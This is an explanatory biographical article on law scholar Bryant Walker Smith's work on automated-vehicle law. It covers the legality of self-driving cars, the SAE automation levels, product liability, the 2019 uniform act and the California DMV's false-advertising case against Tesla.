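# Bryant Walker Smith: from civil engineering to automated vehicle law

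## Engineering and legal training, and the Stanford fellowship (to 2014)

Bryant Walker Smith is an American lawyer and former transportation engineer who teaches at the University of South Carolina and has worked on the law of automated driving since about 2012. His career matters to the law of artificial intelligence because automated cars raised many of its questions early. These cars can kill people on public streets, and legislators, regulators and judges have to decide who is responsible for how they drive, under rules written for human drivers. Smith helped to write definitions and model legislation for that purpose. According to his biography at Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, he has also testified before the US Senate Commerce Committee and advised cities, states, countries and the United Nations.

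### Automated driving, driver assistance and product liability

Automated driving is driving in which a machine system performs the whole driving task, so that no person in the vehicle has to watch the road while the system is on. Driver assistance is a system that steers, brakes or accelerates while a human must still watch the road. A bystander may be unable to tell the two apart. Two cars can hold the same lane at the same speed, each with nobody's hands on the wheel, and the person in one may read a book while the person in the other must be ready for the stopped truck that the system fails to notice. (Engineers divide the territory more finely, into levels of driving automation that Smith later helped to define.)

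Smith wrote a legal exercise about this confusion, *A Self-Driving Crash Test* (Smith, 2012), for a workshop in July 2012. It is set in 2020, when several automakers sell cars that can steer and control their speed over long distances in good conditions. Every owner's manual tells the driver to stay alert, but journalists call the cars self-driving, and an invented firm, Genius Car Co., runs advertisements with a grateful customer. If a driver stops watching the road and hits someone, a lawyer has to ask how to divide the fault between the driver and the company whose advertising encouraged the inattention.

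Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries that defective products cause. In American law, the defect may be in one badly made item, the design of a whole product line, or the warnings that come with it. Most lawsuits over car crashes have instead been about a driver's negligence, or carelessness. Automated driving shifts attention from the driver's conduct toward the machine's design. Stanford CIS's *When your driverless car crashes, who will be responsible?* quotes Smith's warning that "liability" is itself "a poorly understood word". The word may refer to a criminal conviction, a speeding ticket, or the duty to pay an injured person, and a finding against one party seldom clears the others.

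### From civil engineering to trade law

Smith earned a bachelor's degree in civil engineering at the University of Wisconsin and then worked for an engineering consultancy with transportation clients. A few years later he wanted a new challenge, according to the University of South Carolina's *Driven by curiosity*, and moved to New York University, where he earned a law degree (J.D.) and a further degree (LL.M.) in International Legal Studies.

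Smith sees engineering and law as more alike than most people would. He told the university that in both, a client has a goal and the professional works out how to reach it with the available tools under given constraints: "In law, your constraints are ethics; in engineering, your constraints are gravity." The comparison is slightly too simple, because statutes also constrain lawyers. In his longest early paper, Smith tried to find out how much they do.

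His first legal jobs suggested a career in international economic law. He was a fellow at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which governments own jointly, and he clerked for Judge Evan J. Wallach at the US Court of International Trade, the federal court for customs and trade disputes. The three 2009 articles that Smith lists in *Publications* covered the status of water in trade law, reactions to emissions trading in the United States and Europe, and participation in the global climate regime.

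### The Stanford fellowship

By January 2012 Smith was a fellow at both the Center for Internet and Society in Stanford's law school and the Center for Automotive Research in its engineering school (Mortimer, 2012, *Episode Three Some Legal Considerations For the Driverless Car*). He led the university's program on the legal aspects of automated driving. His timing was good, because Google was testing its research cars, and Nevada, Florida and California would all have laws on the subject by the end of the year.

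Much of Smith's work during the fellowship was tracking legislation and bringing people together. He kept a public wiki of state bills. In November 2012 the Center for Internet and Society released a video of a panel on how Nevada had made its law, which Robohub covered in *Stanford hosts panel on making autonomous cars legal* (2012). Smith sat on the panel with the chair of the Nevada Assembly's transportation committee, the director and deputy director of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, and Google's legal director. Nevada had been the first government anywhere to issue a test plate for Google's car, so these were the first people to deal with the practical questions. Smith also helped organize a large research conference on automated driving at Stanford, and in 2014 he and his four fellow organizers published a list of ten research areas to follow.

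In the fall of 2012 he taught a law school course on automated driving. His Stanford biography and Governing's *Bryant Walker Smith*, a contributor's note in a magazine for public officials, both describe it as the first legal course dedicated to the subject. The Wall Street Journal (2012) mentioned the course that December and quoted Smith defending it on the grounds that a teacher can explain torts, the law of civil wrongs, through 18th-century English cases or through modern lawsuits over cars. The newspaper's report confirms that the course existed, but the claim that it was the first rests on Smith's own account.

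### Are automated vehicles legal?

Smith's main work at Stanford was *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States*, a white paper dated November 2012 (Smith, 2012). Its conclusion contradicted many commentators. Wikipedia described autonomous cars as illegal on most public roads, and a *New York Times* op-ed declared them illegal in all 50 states. The journal version, which has the same title, runs to 111 pages (Smith, 2014).

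Smith began from the principle that everything is permitted unless a law prohibits it. He therefore had to look for any law that might forbid automated driving, rather than for one that authorized it. He examined the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, the vehicle safety regulations of the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and the vehicle codes of all fifty states.

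The treaty gave Smith one of his harder problems. It dates from the years when thousands of Americans were shipping their cars to Europe, where they met unfamiliar road customs and drivers of horses and livestock. The United States ratified it in 1950. Article 8 requires every vehicle to have a driver, and drivers "shall at all times be able to control" their vehicles. Smith (2013) pointed out in *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States*, a short blog version of the argument, that no state legislature can repeal the treaty because it is federal law. He had been more guarded in February 2012, when *Backseat Driving* (Smith, 2012) noted that American courts deny some treaties automatic domestic effect, and that even a treaty with such effect does not necessarily give individuals enforceable rights. An opponent of automated driving might still argue, for example, that the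 treaty overrides a state law permitting automated driving, but she would first have to show that the law had harmed her in particular.

Smith gives two reasons to think that automated driving satisfies Article 8, and the first is much stronger. A human in one of the research vehicles of the time could start it, stop it and intervene at any point, and so was able to control it. This reasoning applies to a car with an attentive engineer at the wheel, but not obviously to an empty one. For an empty car, Smith argues that the requirement would probably still be met if the vehicle drove at least as safely, reasonably and lawfully as a human would. Such a vehicle would in substance be under control, whether its legal driver were a human, a computer or a company.

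A judge who keeps close to the text could resist that second step. Article 1 defines a driver as "any person" who drives a vehicle or is in actual physical control of it, and a vehicle can perform well without having such a person. The law treats companies as persons for many purposes, so Smith has a stronger case for the company than for the computer. He also replies that the technology is much more likely to shape how governments read the treaty than the treaty is to shape the technology. That prediction may well be right, but it does not establish what the words mean. The disagreement outlasted the fellowship, and Smith was still setting out competing interpretations of the driver requirement in a 2020 essay, *New Technologies and Old Treaties*.

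New vehicles must be certified to NHTSA's safety standards. Smith (2014), in *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States*, found that the agency's rules do not generally prohibit automated vehicles or place special burdens on them, with the possible exception of one rule about emergency flashers.

State codes were messier because they assume a licensed human driver who can exercise judgment. California's code, for instance, made it reckless driving for a person to drive with willful disregard for safety, which left unclear who commits the offense when no person drives the car. In *Backseat Driving*, Smith wrote that the driver might be the owner, the occupant, whoever switched the system on, the manufacturer, a service provider, some combination of these, or no one. He thought California might get no definitive answer until an officer stopped an automated vehicle, somebody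 contested the ticket, and a court with statewide authority ruled.

Nevada tried to settle in advance who counts as the driver of an autonomous vehicle. The legislature had defined such a vehicle as one that can "drive itself without the active intervention of a human operator". An early draft of the regulations gave the technology the rights and duties of a driver wherever the law did not require a human one. A later draft instead treated the operator as the driver. The operator was the person who causes the vehicle to engage its autonomous mode, whether or not that person is inside. Smith praised the department's effort and asked what counts as causing the system to engage, whether the person who causes it must be a human being, and whether an agency can name a driver for a vehicle that, by statute, drives itself.

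The clearest obstacle that Smith found in any state was New York's rule against operating a moving vehicle without "at least one hand" on the steering mechanism, as quoted in Stanford CIS's *Are Autonomous Cars Even Legal?* Read literally, the rule does not outlaw automated driving, because it requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel but, as Smith observed, does not require them to steer. A New Yorker could therefore ride lawfully in an automated car with one hand resting on a wheel that turns by itself. The rule would still make the technology less useful, and it would make a car with nobody inside very hard to defend. Smith's white paper describes such obstacles to automated vehicles in a passage quoted in *A summary* (2013): current law "may nonetheless discourage their introduction or complicate their operation."

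Other rules hinder automated driving in less obvious ways. The District of Columbia required drivers to give their full time and attention to driving, which defeats much of the purpose of a car that does not need them. Minimum following distances may prevent platoons, groups of vehicles that travel close together under computer control. Nearly every code requires driving to be reasonable, prudent or safe. Officers and courts apply those words afterward to decisions a human made in the moment, but designers make the important decisions for an automated car months or years before it meets the situation. Smith did not claim to know whether courts would require such a car to match a reasonable human driver or to do better.

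The title includes "probably" because Smith found no law that categorically prohibits automated driving, but many with key words ("driver", "control", "prudent") that nobody had yet tested on a machine. Whether those laws allow automated driving depends on who applies them. "It comes down to a question of interpretation or enforcement discretion," he says in Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?*. He adds that a state that welcomes automated driving may find that its laws already allow it, while a state that resists will likely find the reverse. The presumption of legality gives a developer a starting point for argument but little protection against a hostile police department.

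If automated vehicles were probably legal already, then Nevada, Florida and California had regulated them, not legalized them as newspapers reported. Nevada required both the vehicle and its operator to register specially with the state. A developer in neighboring Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, faced no such requirement. Smith still saw some value in the new statutes, since "definitely legal" is worth more to a company than "probably legal". The Daily Journal, which interviewed him about California's statute, wrote that the state had made testing "expressly legal", which was accurate because the statute made explicit what was probably legal before.

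He also did not think that the law was keeping such cars out of showrooms. In a Robohub piece, he recalled a 2013 radio program on which a reporter said that "the technology is here". Smith answered that nobody had designed the research vehicles to drive unsupervised in a full range of conditions, or shown that they could do so at a reasonable level of risk.

Lawyers and economists noticed the paper quickly. Tyler Cowen linked to it on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, and Anderson (2013), in *Readings*, recommended it on the national security law site Lawfare, commenting that the answer was less obvious than readers might have thought. Smith attached draft language for states that wanted to clarify their codes and five recommendations meant to increase certainty without premature regulation. He first recommended a common vocabulary for lawyers, engineers and the public, which he worked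 on for years afterward. He also asked NHTSA to indicate what it planned to regulate and when, and asked the states to work out how their codes apply to vehicles with and without an identifiable human operator. He wanted the United States to follow efforts to amend or interpret the 1968 Vienna Convention, a similar treaty that does not bind it, and he called for more research on trucks, buses and taxis.

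### More miles

Smith's other large paper of 2012, *Managing Autonomous Transportation Demand* in the Santa Clara Law Review, is closer to his first profession, civil engineering. After introducing four traffic engineering concepts, Smith argues that automation could make people travel much more, and that the extra travel could undermine the reductions in congestion and emissions that enthusiasts were promising.

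Some standard terms make the argument easier to follow. Vehicle-miles traveled is the total distance that all vehicles cover, so ten cars that each go five miles add up to fifty. A road's capacity is the number of vehicles that can pass along it in an hour. The value of travel time is the money that would compensate a person for an hour lost to travel. Elasticity is the percentage change in travel for each one percent change in its cost. Induced travel is the additional driving that results when driving becomes cheaper or faster.

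The driver's time is a large part of the burden of many trips, because she can do little else while she drives. Automated driving lets her work, read or sleep, which makes time in the car less of a burden, so people accept more of it. They take trips they would have skipped, or buy a cheaper house farther from work.

An example with invented numbers shows how the gains can disappear. A driver makes a ten-mile trip in 20 minutes. Fuel and wear cost her 50 cents a mile, or $5. She values her time at $15 an hour, so the 20 minutes cost another $5, for a total of $10. If automated driving halves the cost of her time, the trip costs $7.50, a quarter less. Suppose that everyone is in her position and that the elasticity is 0.8, so that people drive 0.8 percent farther for each one percent fall in cost. Total miles then rise by 20 percent. If automated cars also use 15 percent less fuel per mile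 because they accelerate and brake smoothly, total fuel use is 1.20 × 0.85 = 1.02 times what it was, or 2 percent more. If closer spacing between cars has also raised road capacity by 20 percent, the additional traffic uses up that capacity.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity. If it is 0.4 instead of 0.8, miles rise by 10 percent and fuel use falls by 6.5 percent, a little under half of the promised saving. *Forecasting the Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Energy Use* (2019) estimated how Americans' driving responds to the combined cost of fuel and time, and cautioned that existing predictions of induced travel may rest on the wrong values.

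Smith argued that law can manage the additional travel, and the sprawl that may follow it, by making travelers bear more of the costs they impose on others. The standard example is a charge for driving on crowded roads at busy hours. The time freed from driving also benefits passengers, and *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), by Smith and Matthew Wansley, cites the 2012 article on this point when it discusses the advantages of automated driving.

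Later modelling mostly supports the direction of his argument, but the estimated size of the effect varies widely and depends largely on the assumptions. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) reviews several simulations of privately owned automated cars. In one, halving the value of travel time increased distance driven by 49 percent. In another, of the Chicago area, distance driven rose only 3 percent when a fifth of the cars were automated and their users valued travel time a quarter less. The same Chicago study found a 79 percent rise when every car was automated, the value of time fell by 75 percent and road capacity was much greater.

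Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly combined about 25 earlier studies in a 2026 synthesis and found a baseline increase of roughly 6 percent in miles driven (Auto Connected Car News, *Autonomous Vehicles Could Create More Gridlock*, 2026). This contradicts the early industry claim that efficient routing would reduce driving. In the example above, however, a 15 percent saving per mile would still leave fuel use about 10 percent lower, even with 6 percent more miles. Some of the added travel is also beneficial. Streetsblog USA (2026), in a report on the same synthesis that was otherwise critical of the cars, noted better access for older people, children and people whose disabilities prevent them from driving. Smith has made a similar point about people the present system leaves out.

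In *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, Riggs argues that most of the studies Naz and Mattingly combined are simulations or rely on old travel surveys, and that few use data from automated vehicles in service. This objection applies more strongly to researchers writing now than to Smith, who had no such vehicles to observe in 2012. Data from robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a human driver, would only partly answer it. A passenger who pays a fare for every trip has more reason to keep trips short than someone who owns the car and can sleep through the commute.

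## South Carolina, common definitions and model law (2014 to 2021)

Smith left Stanford for the University of South Carolina, where he became an assistant professor of law and, by courtesy, of engineering. A courtesy appointment is a title in a second department, usually without salary or regular duties. He probably moved in 2014 or soon after. He was still a Stanford fellow when he circulated a draft of *Proximity-Driven Liability* in November 2013 (Smith, 2013), and press reports still called him one in April 2014. An early Robohub biography places him in South Carolina and describes that article, published in 2014, as "recent". He remained an affiliate scholar at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society and has since become an associate professor.

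By the time he moved, he was already helping to write the common vocabulary that his white paper had recommended.

### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards organization, published the first version of its standard J3016 in January 2014. The standard defines six levels of driving automation. Smith coauthored them, according to the *Profile* published by PAVE, a group that educates the public about automated vehicles. The levels classify driving features by who performs the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to what happens there, planning maneuvers, and making the vehicle conspicuous to others, for example by signaling. The task does not include choosing the destination.

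| Level | What the machine does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and steps in whenever necessary |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task in some conditions | May stop watching, but must take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Performs the whole task in some conditions, and reaches a safer state by itself if it cannot continue | May be only a passenger |
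| 5 | Does the same wherever and whenever a human could drive | May be only a passenger |

Driver assistance ends at Level 2 and automated driving begins at Level 3. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model state laws, gives everyday examples in its summary *The Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act (2019)*. Adaptive cruise control with lane centering is Level 2, a system that drives through traffic jams but may ask the human to take over is Level 3, and a local driverless taxi is Level 4. A car with a lower level can be more useful, since a Level 2 sedan can cross the country while a Level 4 shuttle may never leave a campus.

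At Smith's urging, the SAE committee avoided the term "control" in the standard's draft definitions, because engineers and lawyers understand it differently. An engineer who says that a computer controls a car's speed may mean only that it adjusts the throttle. A lawyer may regard a person in "actual physical control" of a car as its driver, with a driver's legal duties. By about 2017 Smith also chaired the committee's planning task force.

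A serious objection to the levels is that they depend on what a developer claims about its system. A company could put an employee behind the wheel of a prototype that it hopes will one day drive itself, call the system Level 2, and argue that the rules for automated vehicles do not apply. The reply is that a definition based on performance would be worse, because a system would stop counting as automated driving whenever it crashed, which is when its legal classification matters most. According to the comments to the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019), an automated driving system that fails is still an automated driving system. This approach works well for systems that fall short of their developers' claims, but less well for developers that claim too little. In those cases, a regulator needs the power to look beyond the level a developer claims.

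SAE revised the standard in 2016, 2018 and 2021 and kept the six levels each time. A bill that the Texas Legislature considered in 2025 uses these levels to define an automated driving system as one capable of Level 3, 4 or 5 automation.

### What a seller knows about its products

Although definitions help establish who was driving, they do not settle who pays when someone is hurt. Smith's two main articles on liability address that question.

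A twentieth-century manufacturer usually knew little about what happened to a product after selling it, but a company that sells connected products may know where each one is, who is using it and how, and may be able to alter it remotely. In *Proximity-Driven Liability*, Smith calls this combination of information, access and control "proximity" and argues that it could expand what sellers owe to the people their products endanger.

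His clearest example is the duty to warn customers about a danger discovered after the sale. The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, an influential 1998 summary of American law, would require a warning only if the seller knows or has reason to know of a substantial risk, can identify the people to warn and assume they are unaware of the danger, and can reach them with a warning they can act on. The risk must also be great enough to justify the burden of warning them. These conditions protected a company that had sold a million toasters to strangers, but they offer much less protection to an automaker that receives reports of unusual braking from its cars, has the owners' contact details, and can put a message on every dashboard.

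A duty to update products is harder to establish, because courts have repeatedly refused to recognize one. An Illinois appeals court objected in 1999 that such a duty would make manufacturers guarantee that old products always met current safety standards. Smith gives two reasons why connected products might change the outcome. An update can resemble a new sale, so a court might ask what the company knew when it issued the update instead of when the customer bought the car. An update can also amount to a recall, and a company that undertakes a recall must do so with reasonable care. Tesla had begun updating its cars' software remotely in 2012, and one early update changed how the car drove, making it creep forward when the driver took her foot off the accelerator.

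Proximity may also extend a company's duties to people who have never dealt with it. Smith imagines a firm that supplies digital maps for automated vehicles and could discover from them that children have strung a zipline across a street at truck height. Once the firm can see the danger, it has a harder time arguing that the injury was unforeseeable.

Smith also argues the reverse, that fear of liability may lead companies to stay closer to their products. His example is makers of small aircraft, whose planes were on average 37 years old in 2010. By the mid-1980s these companies sold fewer than a thousand planes a year, and the price of each had to help cover claims over tens of thousands of old ones. An automaker could avoid that position by leasing its cars and retiring them on schedule. It could also restrict automated driving to roads and weather it trusted, and charge a subscription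 so that each car kept earning money toward the claims it might cause. It could instead keep the cars and sell rides.

Smith hedged most of this argument with "could" and "may", and courts need not adopt it. His theory also gives companies a reason not to collect data, since a seller without it is responsible for less. He doubts that sellers could easily stay ignorant, because so much information now reaches them whether they want it or not. Privacy is a harder problem, because a duty to protect people by monitoring products is also a reason to monitor people. Smith acknowledges this danger but does not resolve it.

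### A bigger slice of a smaller pie

Smith returned to liability in *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017) and concluded that existing law, "while imperfect, is probably compatible" with the adoption of automated cars. At the time, many people were describing liability as a problem to solve before anyone could sell them. Smith expected the industry to bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie" because automated driving should cause fewer crashes, but a larger share of those that remain will lead to claims against companies.

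Manufacturers could pay more even if the total cost of crashes fell. Suppose, using invented figures, that crashes cost $100 billion a year and manufacturers pay 5 percent of that, or $5 billion. If automated driving halved the total but raised their share to 40 percent, they would pay $20 billion, four times as much as before, while society saved $50 billion. At that share, the total would have to fall to $12.5 billion for manufacturers to pay no more than they did originally. Smith expected the industry's costs to be large but not extraordinary. He described his own figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and called his simplifying assumption that every trip would be automated "pure fantasy".

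He also predicted how lawyers would argue these cases. An injured person could say that the system performed unreasonably if a human driver or a comparable automated system would have done better in the same situation. Either comparison might be enough. In one of his examples, a careless driver runs a stop sign and hits an automated car that had the right of way. Nobody would blame a human driver who was hit this way, but a jury might still expect the automated system to notice that the other car was not slowing down and to get out of its way. The manufacturer could then owe some or all of the damages. Evidence that the system had prevented thousands of other crashes would generally be irrelevant.

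The two comparisons can give different results, as a collision in February 2016 shows. One of Google's research cars pulled out in front of a public bus after predicting that the bus would yield. The test driver made the same prediction and did not intervene. A claimant would have had trouble showing that a human would have done better, but could have argued that a better system would have been better at predicting how buses behave. Google later changed its software to predict that buses and other large vehicles were less likely to yield.

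To defend his conclusion, Smith has to answer an objection that Marchant and Lindor (2012) had made in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*. They argued that moving liability from drivers to manufacturers could discourage companies from selling automated cars even if those cars were safer overall. The company would pay for the crashes its cars caused, while most of the benefit from the crashes those cars prevented would go to other people.

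Smith answers that companies can recover predictable costs through their prices, just as drivers already pay for crashes through insurance. He concedes that this argument has an important weakness, because many drivers carry little insurance and have few assets, so their victims absorb much of the loss. A conventional car can therefore look cheaper than a safer automated one whose price includes the full cost of its crashes. Elsewhere he proposed that states require ordinary drivers to carry much more insurance. He also favored selling rides rather than cars, which spares customers a high purchase price and lets companies adjust prices as claims come in. Both replies are sensible, but they rely on changes outside product liability law. Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* argues more confidently that existing tort and contract law is generally well equipped for driverless cars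 and that broad new liability statutes are unnecessary.

Manufacturers may have less to fear from the present law than some of their victims do. In the verdicts Smith collected for deaths involving motor vehicles, defendants won 38 percent of the negligence cases and 64 percent of the product liability cases. When plaintiffs won, the median award was $2 million for negligence and $5 million for product liability. For injuries of all kinds, the medians were $30,000 for negligence and $2 million for product liability. Smith suggests that the expense of proving a defect deters people with less severe injuries from bringing product liability claims. A pedestrian with a broken wrist can sue a careless driver at modest cost, but may not find a lawyer willing to hire software experts for a case against an automaker. She would do better if manufacturers routinely settled small claims, as insurers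 do, but product liability law does not require them to.

### The uniform act of 2019

Smith had more direct influence on legislation as a reporter for the Uniform Law Commission, a nonprofit organization. A reporter drafts the text for a committee, which decides what it will say. He served first on a committee that studied the state regulation of driverless cars and then on the one that wrote the Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act, which the commission approved in July 2019. ATPRC's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act Implications for Alabama* (2021) explains that a uniform act is a proposal and becomes law only in states that adopt it.

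The state codes that Smith studied in 2012 left open who the driver was, but the act names one driver, the "automated driving provider". This is a company that volunteers for the role, an idea Smith had already used in his *Model State Automated Driving Law* of 2017.

A company becomes a provider by making a declaration to the state's motor vehicle agency. To qualify, it must have taken a substantial part in developing an automated driving system, have submitted a safety self-assessment to NHTSA, or be registered with NHTSA as a manufacturer of vehicles or vehicle equipment. It then states, under penalty of perjury, that it can carry out a provider's responsibilities and that sufficient evidence shows its system can obey the rules of the road. The agency may investigate the company at the company's expense, and may refuse or withdraw recognition at any time.

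Next, the provider designates the vehicles it will take responsibility for. The owner of an automated vehicle cannot register it without this designation or use it on public roads without registration. Few people would buy a car they could not register, so a manufacturer has a strong reason to volunteer as the provider or to find another company that will.

The provider is the vehicle's only legal driver while the automated system is driving. It must take reasonable steps to follow traffic law, and it is responsible for violations. A company therefore does not break the law merely by designing a car that can cross a double yellow line for safety, but it does get the ticket if the car speeds. If the system stops working, the company remains the driver until a human deliberately takes over. Under the act, an occupant does not need a license if the car drives itself from door to door, but does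 if it drives itself only on freeways, because the car cannot complete the trip without a human driver.

The act applies to Levels 3 to 5 and excludes testing, driver assistance and remote driving. It leaves other legal remedies in place, so an injured person would still have to rely on the negligence and product liability law that Smith had analyzed.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* welcomed most of the act. But the institute, which favors light regulation, advised states not to adopt it until the commission had fixed two problems, one of them the limits on who may become a provider. The act's commentary gives this complaint some support, because it suggests that a provider might be an insurer or a fleet operator, yet many of these companies would not meet any of the three qualifications. The commentary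 defends the limits on the ground that safe operation will probably need a technically competent company to supply updates and support. A state could keep that protection and still let an insurer qualify jointly with a developer.

No state appears to have enacted the uniform act by December 2026. Washington considered a bill based on the provider idea, but commenters told the Washington State Autonomous Vehicle Work Group in 2020 that the framework was good, the safety details were too thin and the need for a law was not urgent. In Alabama, where ATPRC had studied the act, an early text of a 2024 bill made the vehicle's owner its operator, whereas the uniform act would have given that role to a provider. The legislature passed a version of that bill, *Alabama Senate Bill SB226*, in May 2024. States were still considering laws on autonomous vehicles in 2025, when News From The States counted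 67 bills in 25 states, but many had already written their own laws by 2019 and probably had little interest in replacing them.

### Committees and the road treaties

Soon after his move, Smith was chairing the Emerging Technology Law Committee of the Transportation Research Board, a part of the National Academies that brings together researchers and officials. He still chaired it around the beginning of 2017, when he was also a member of the US Department of Transportation's Advisory Committee on Automation in Transportation and an adjunct professor at the University of Michigan Law School.

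He became co-director of the University of Michigan's Project on Law and Mobility. In 2020 the *Journal of Law and Mobility* published his list of questions for reporters to ask when a company announces progress in automated driving. He told PAVE that much public knowledge of the subject was "worse than second-hand", because people hear about headlines on articles that paraphrase other articles about a press release. When PAVE asked what stood in the way of public acceptance, he said this was "the wrong question" because acceptance should follow demonstrated benefit.

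His international work centered on the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, the United Nations body that looks after the road traffic conventions. In *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2020) he discussed competing interpretations of the conventions' requirement that every vehicle have a driver, and the forum's attempts to reach a consensus. In May 2022 he wrote a paper for the forum on what a new international agreement about automated vehicles might cover.

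Smith's two model laws try to satisfy the requirement in different ways. The 2017 model law declares automated driving consistent with Article 8 of the Convention on Road Traffic because the system does what a conventional driver would otherwise do, and because safer roads are one of the treaty's aims. The uniform act treats the provider, a legal person, as the driver. This fits more easily with the treaty's definition of a driver as "any person", but a government that reads "person" to mean a human being could reject both approaches.

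The parties to the 1968 Vienna Convention avoided the argument by amending the text. Under the amendment, in force since July 2022, a vehicle meets the driver requirement while it uses an automated driving system that complies with the relevant technical rules and domestic law. The 1949 Geneva Convention, which binds the United States, has no such amendment, so American lawyers still have to rely on interpretation.

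## Adviser and witness on Tesla and federal law (2021 to 2026)

In December 2021 Smith wrote that Tesla was testing automated vehicles in California without following the state's rules for such tests. The company was letting selected customers use an unfinished (beta) version of the system it markets as "Full Self-Driving". Tesla had told the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the system was a Level 2 feature, meaning driver assistance, which would put it outside the testing rules. Smith (2021) argued in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* that the rules applied despite this classification.

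### Unfinished automated driving

California's statute covers technology that can drive a vehicle "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Despite that wording, the statute can cover a car whose driver has to monitor it, because the legislature also wrote rules for test drivers, who must sit in the driver's seat, watch what the vehicle does and be ready to take over. Those rules would never apply if having a driver monitor the vehicle were enough to exclude it from the statute.

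Smith's solution, in an essay reprinted by Robohub (2022), is that a system under development may already be able to drive itself, but not safely, which is why the human is there. He offers an analogy he admits is imperfect: some children can drive a car, but it is less clear that they can do it safely.

He had made the same argument against Uber in 2016 but treated Tesla's Autopilot more gently then. Uber called its cars self-driving and put them on the road to develop them, whereas Tesla did not describe Autopilot that way and its customers were simply traveling. By 2021 the customers' purpose had not changed, but Tesla was using the words "full self-driving" and distributing software it called a beta.

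Smith distinguishes a system's functional level, what its developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, what the developer hopes it will eventually do. "Full Self-Driving" was functionally driver assistance and aspirationally automated driving. Tesla's own instructions supported his argument by warning users that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Elon Musk, the chief executive, said Tesla needed a public beta because it could not test every hardware configuration in all conditions internally. California lets a manufacturer designate non-employees as test drivers, so customers could fill the role.

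This partly closes a gap in the levels of driving automation, which a developer can exploit by classifying its system at too low a level. SAE now cautions in its standard against classifying a feature as driver assistance merely because road tests require supervision, but Smith acknowledged that the version cited in California's regulations lacked that language. His argument also requires evidence of the developer's goal for the system. Tesla had stated its goal in the product's name, but understatement would be harder to prove against a company that had identical software and said less about its goal.

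### Tesla's objection to the consultants

The DMV was reviewing the technology itself, and it hired Smith as one of three outside consultants. The others were Michael Wagner, who ran an autonomous vehicle safety company, and Steven Shladover, a transportation research engineer at Berkeley. On October 26, 2022, Tesla demonstrated the beta system at the department's Sacramento headquarters, as Transport Topics reported in *Tesla Gives Demo to California DMV Probing Self-Driving Claims*. The head of the Highway Patrol and a deputy secretary from the state transportation agency attended. By then, access to the beta had expanded from a select few drivers to about 160,000 in North America.

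A month earlier Jennifer Cohen, who led Tesla's policy work in California, had questioned by email whether the department should include consultants "that have made negative public statements about Tesla". She added that Tesla had received no assurance that the consultants' bias did not affect its treatment by the department. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla Gave FSD Beta Demo To California DMV*, Tesla wanted at least two of the consultants excluded, and the department did not agree. Miguel Acosta, the department's autonomous vehicle chief, thanked Tesla for its cooperation and replied that the consultants were helping the department examine technology in use on California roads.

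That reply did not address the complaint, which had some merit. Smith had publicly argued that Tesla was violating rules the department enforces. He had also said, in a remark Stanford CIS reproduces under *Tesla 'full self-driving' vehicles can't drive themselves*, that the name had moved beyond misleading to "something that could be called fraudulent". A regulator that hires him to look at Tesla has a fair idea of what he will think. Still, few people know both the technology and the statute well, and most of those who do have published opinions. Tesla could read Smith's reasons and answer them, which it could not have done with a consultant who kept his views private.

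### The advertising case

The California DMV's case against Tesla concerned advertising, not testing. In its original accusation, *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Tesla Inc* (2022), the department objected to the labels "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to two descriptions on Tesla's website. One said that the system was designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The other said that customers would only need to get in and tell the car where to go. If they said nothing, the car would check their calendar and take them to their next appointment. It would park itself after they got out.

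Tesla had also published a disclaimer saying that the features available at the time required active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The department answered that the disclaimer contradicted the labels and so did not cure them.

The case began in 2022, although the DMV's own later press releases date the accusations to November 2023. The original accusation, which concerned Tesla's license to sell cars, is stamped as filed in July 2022, and an attached declaration shows that the department served it on July 28 of that year. In November 2023, the department filed an amended complaint, as Transport Topics explains in *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*.

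Tesla asked an administrative judge to dismiss the California DMV's false advertising case and lost in June 2024, though Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) noted that the ruling did not decide the merits. Tesla argued that the First Amendment protected its advertising, that the DMV had taken its statements out of context, and that it had told customers plainly what the cars could not do. In a February 2024 filing quoted in Transport Topics's *Tesla to Fight California's Claim It Overhypes Autopilot*, Tesla said it had made clear "repeatedly and explicitly" that its vehicles needed an active driver. It also argued that the DMV had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

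The disclosures are the best of these points, since a buyer who read everything would have learned that she had to watch the road. The free speech argument adds little, because American law gives misleading commercial advertising very little protection, so the dispute still depends on whether the words mislead. A regulator's delay in objecting does not make a label accurate, but Tesla had a fairer complaint about being punished for a name that the department had tolerated for years.

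The hearing took place on July 21–25, 2025. Smith testified as an expert witness for the DMV, as Stanford CIS notes under *Elon Musk's self-driving Tesla lies are finally catching up to him*. On November 20, the judge issued a proposed decision finding Tesla's use of both names misleading and unlawful. Electrek quotes her as writing that the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". She proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California.

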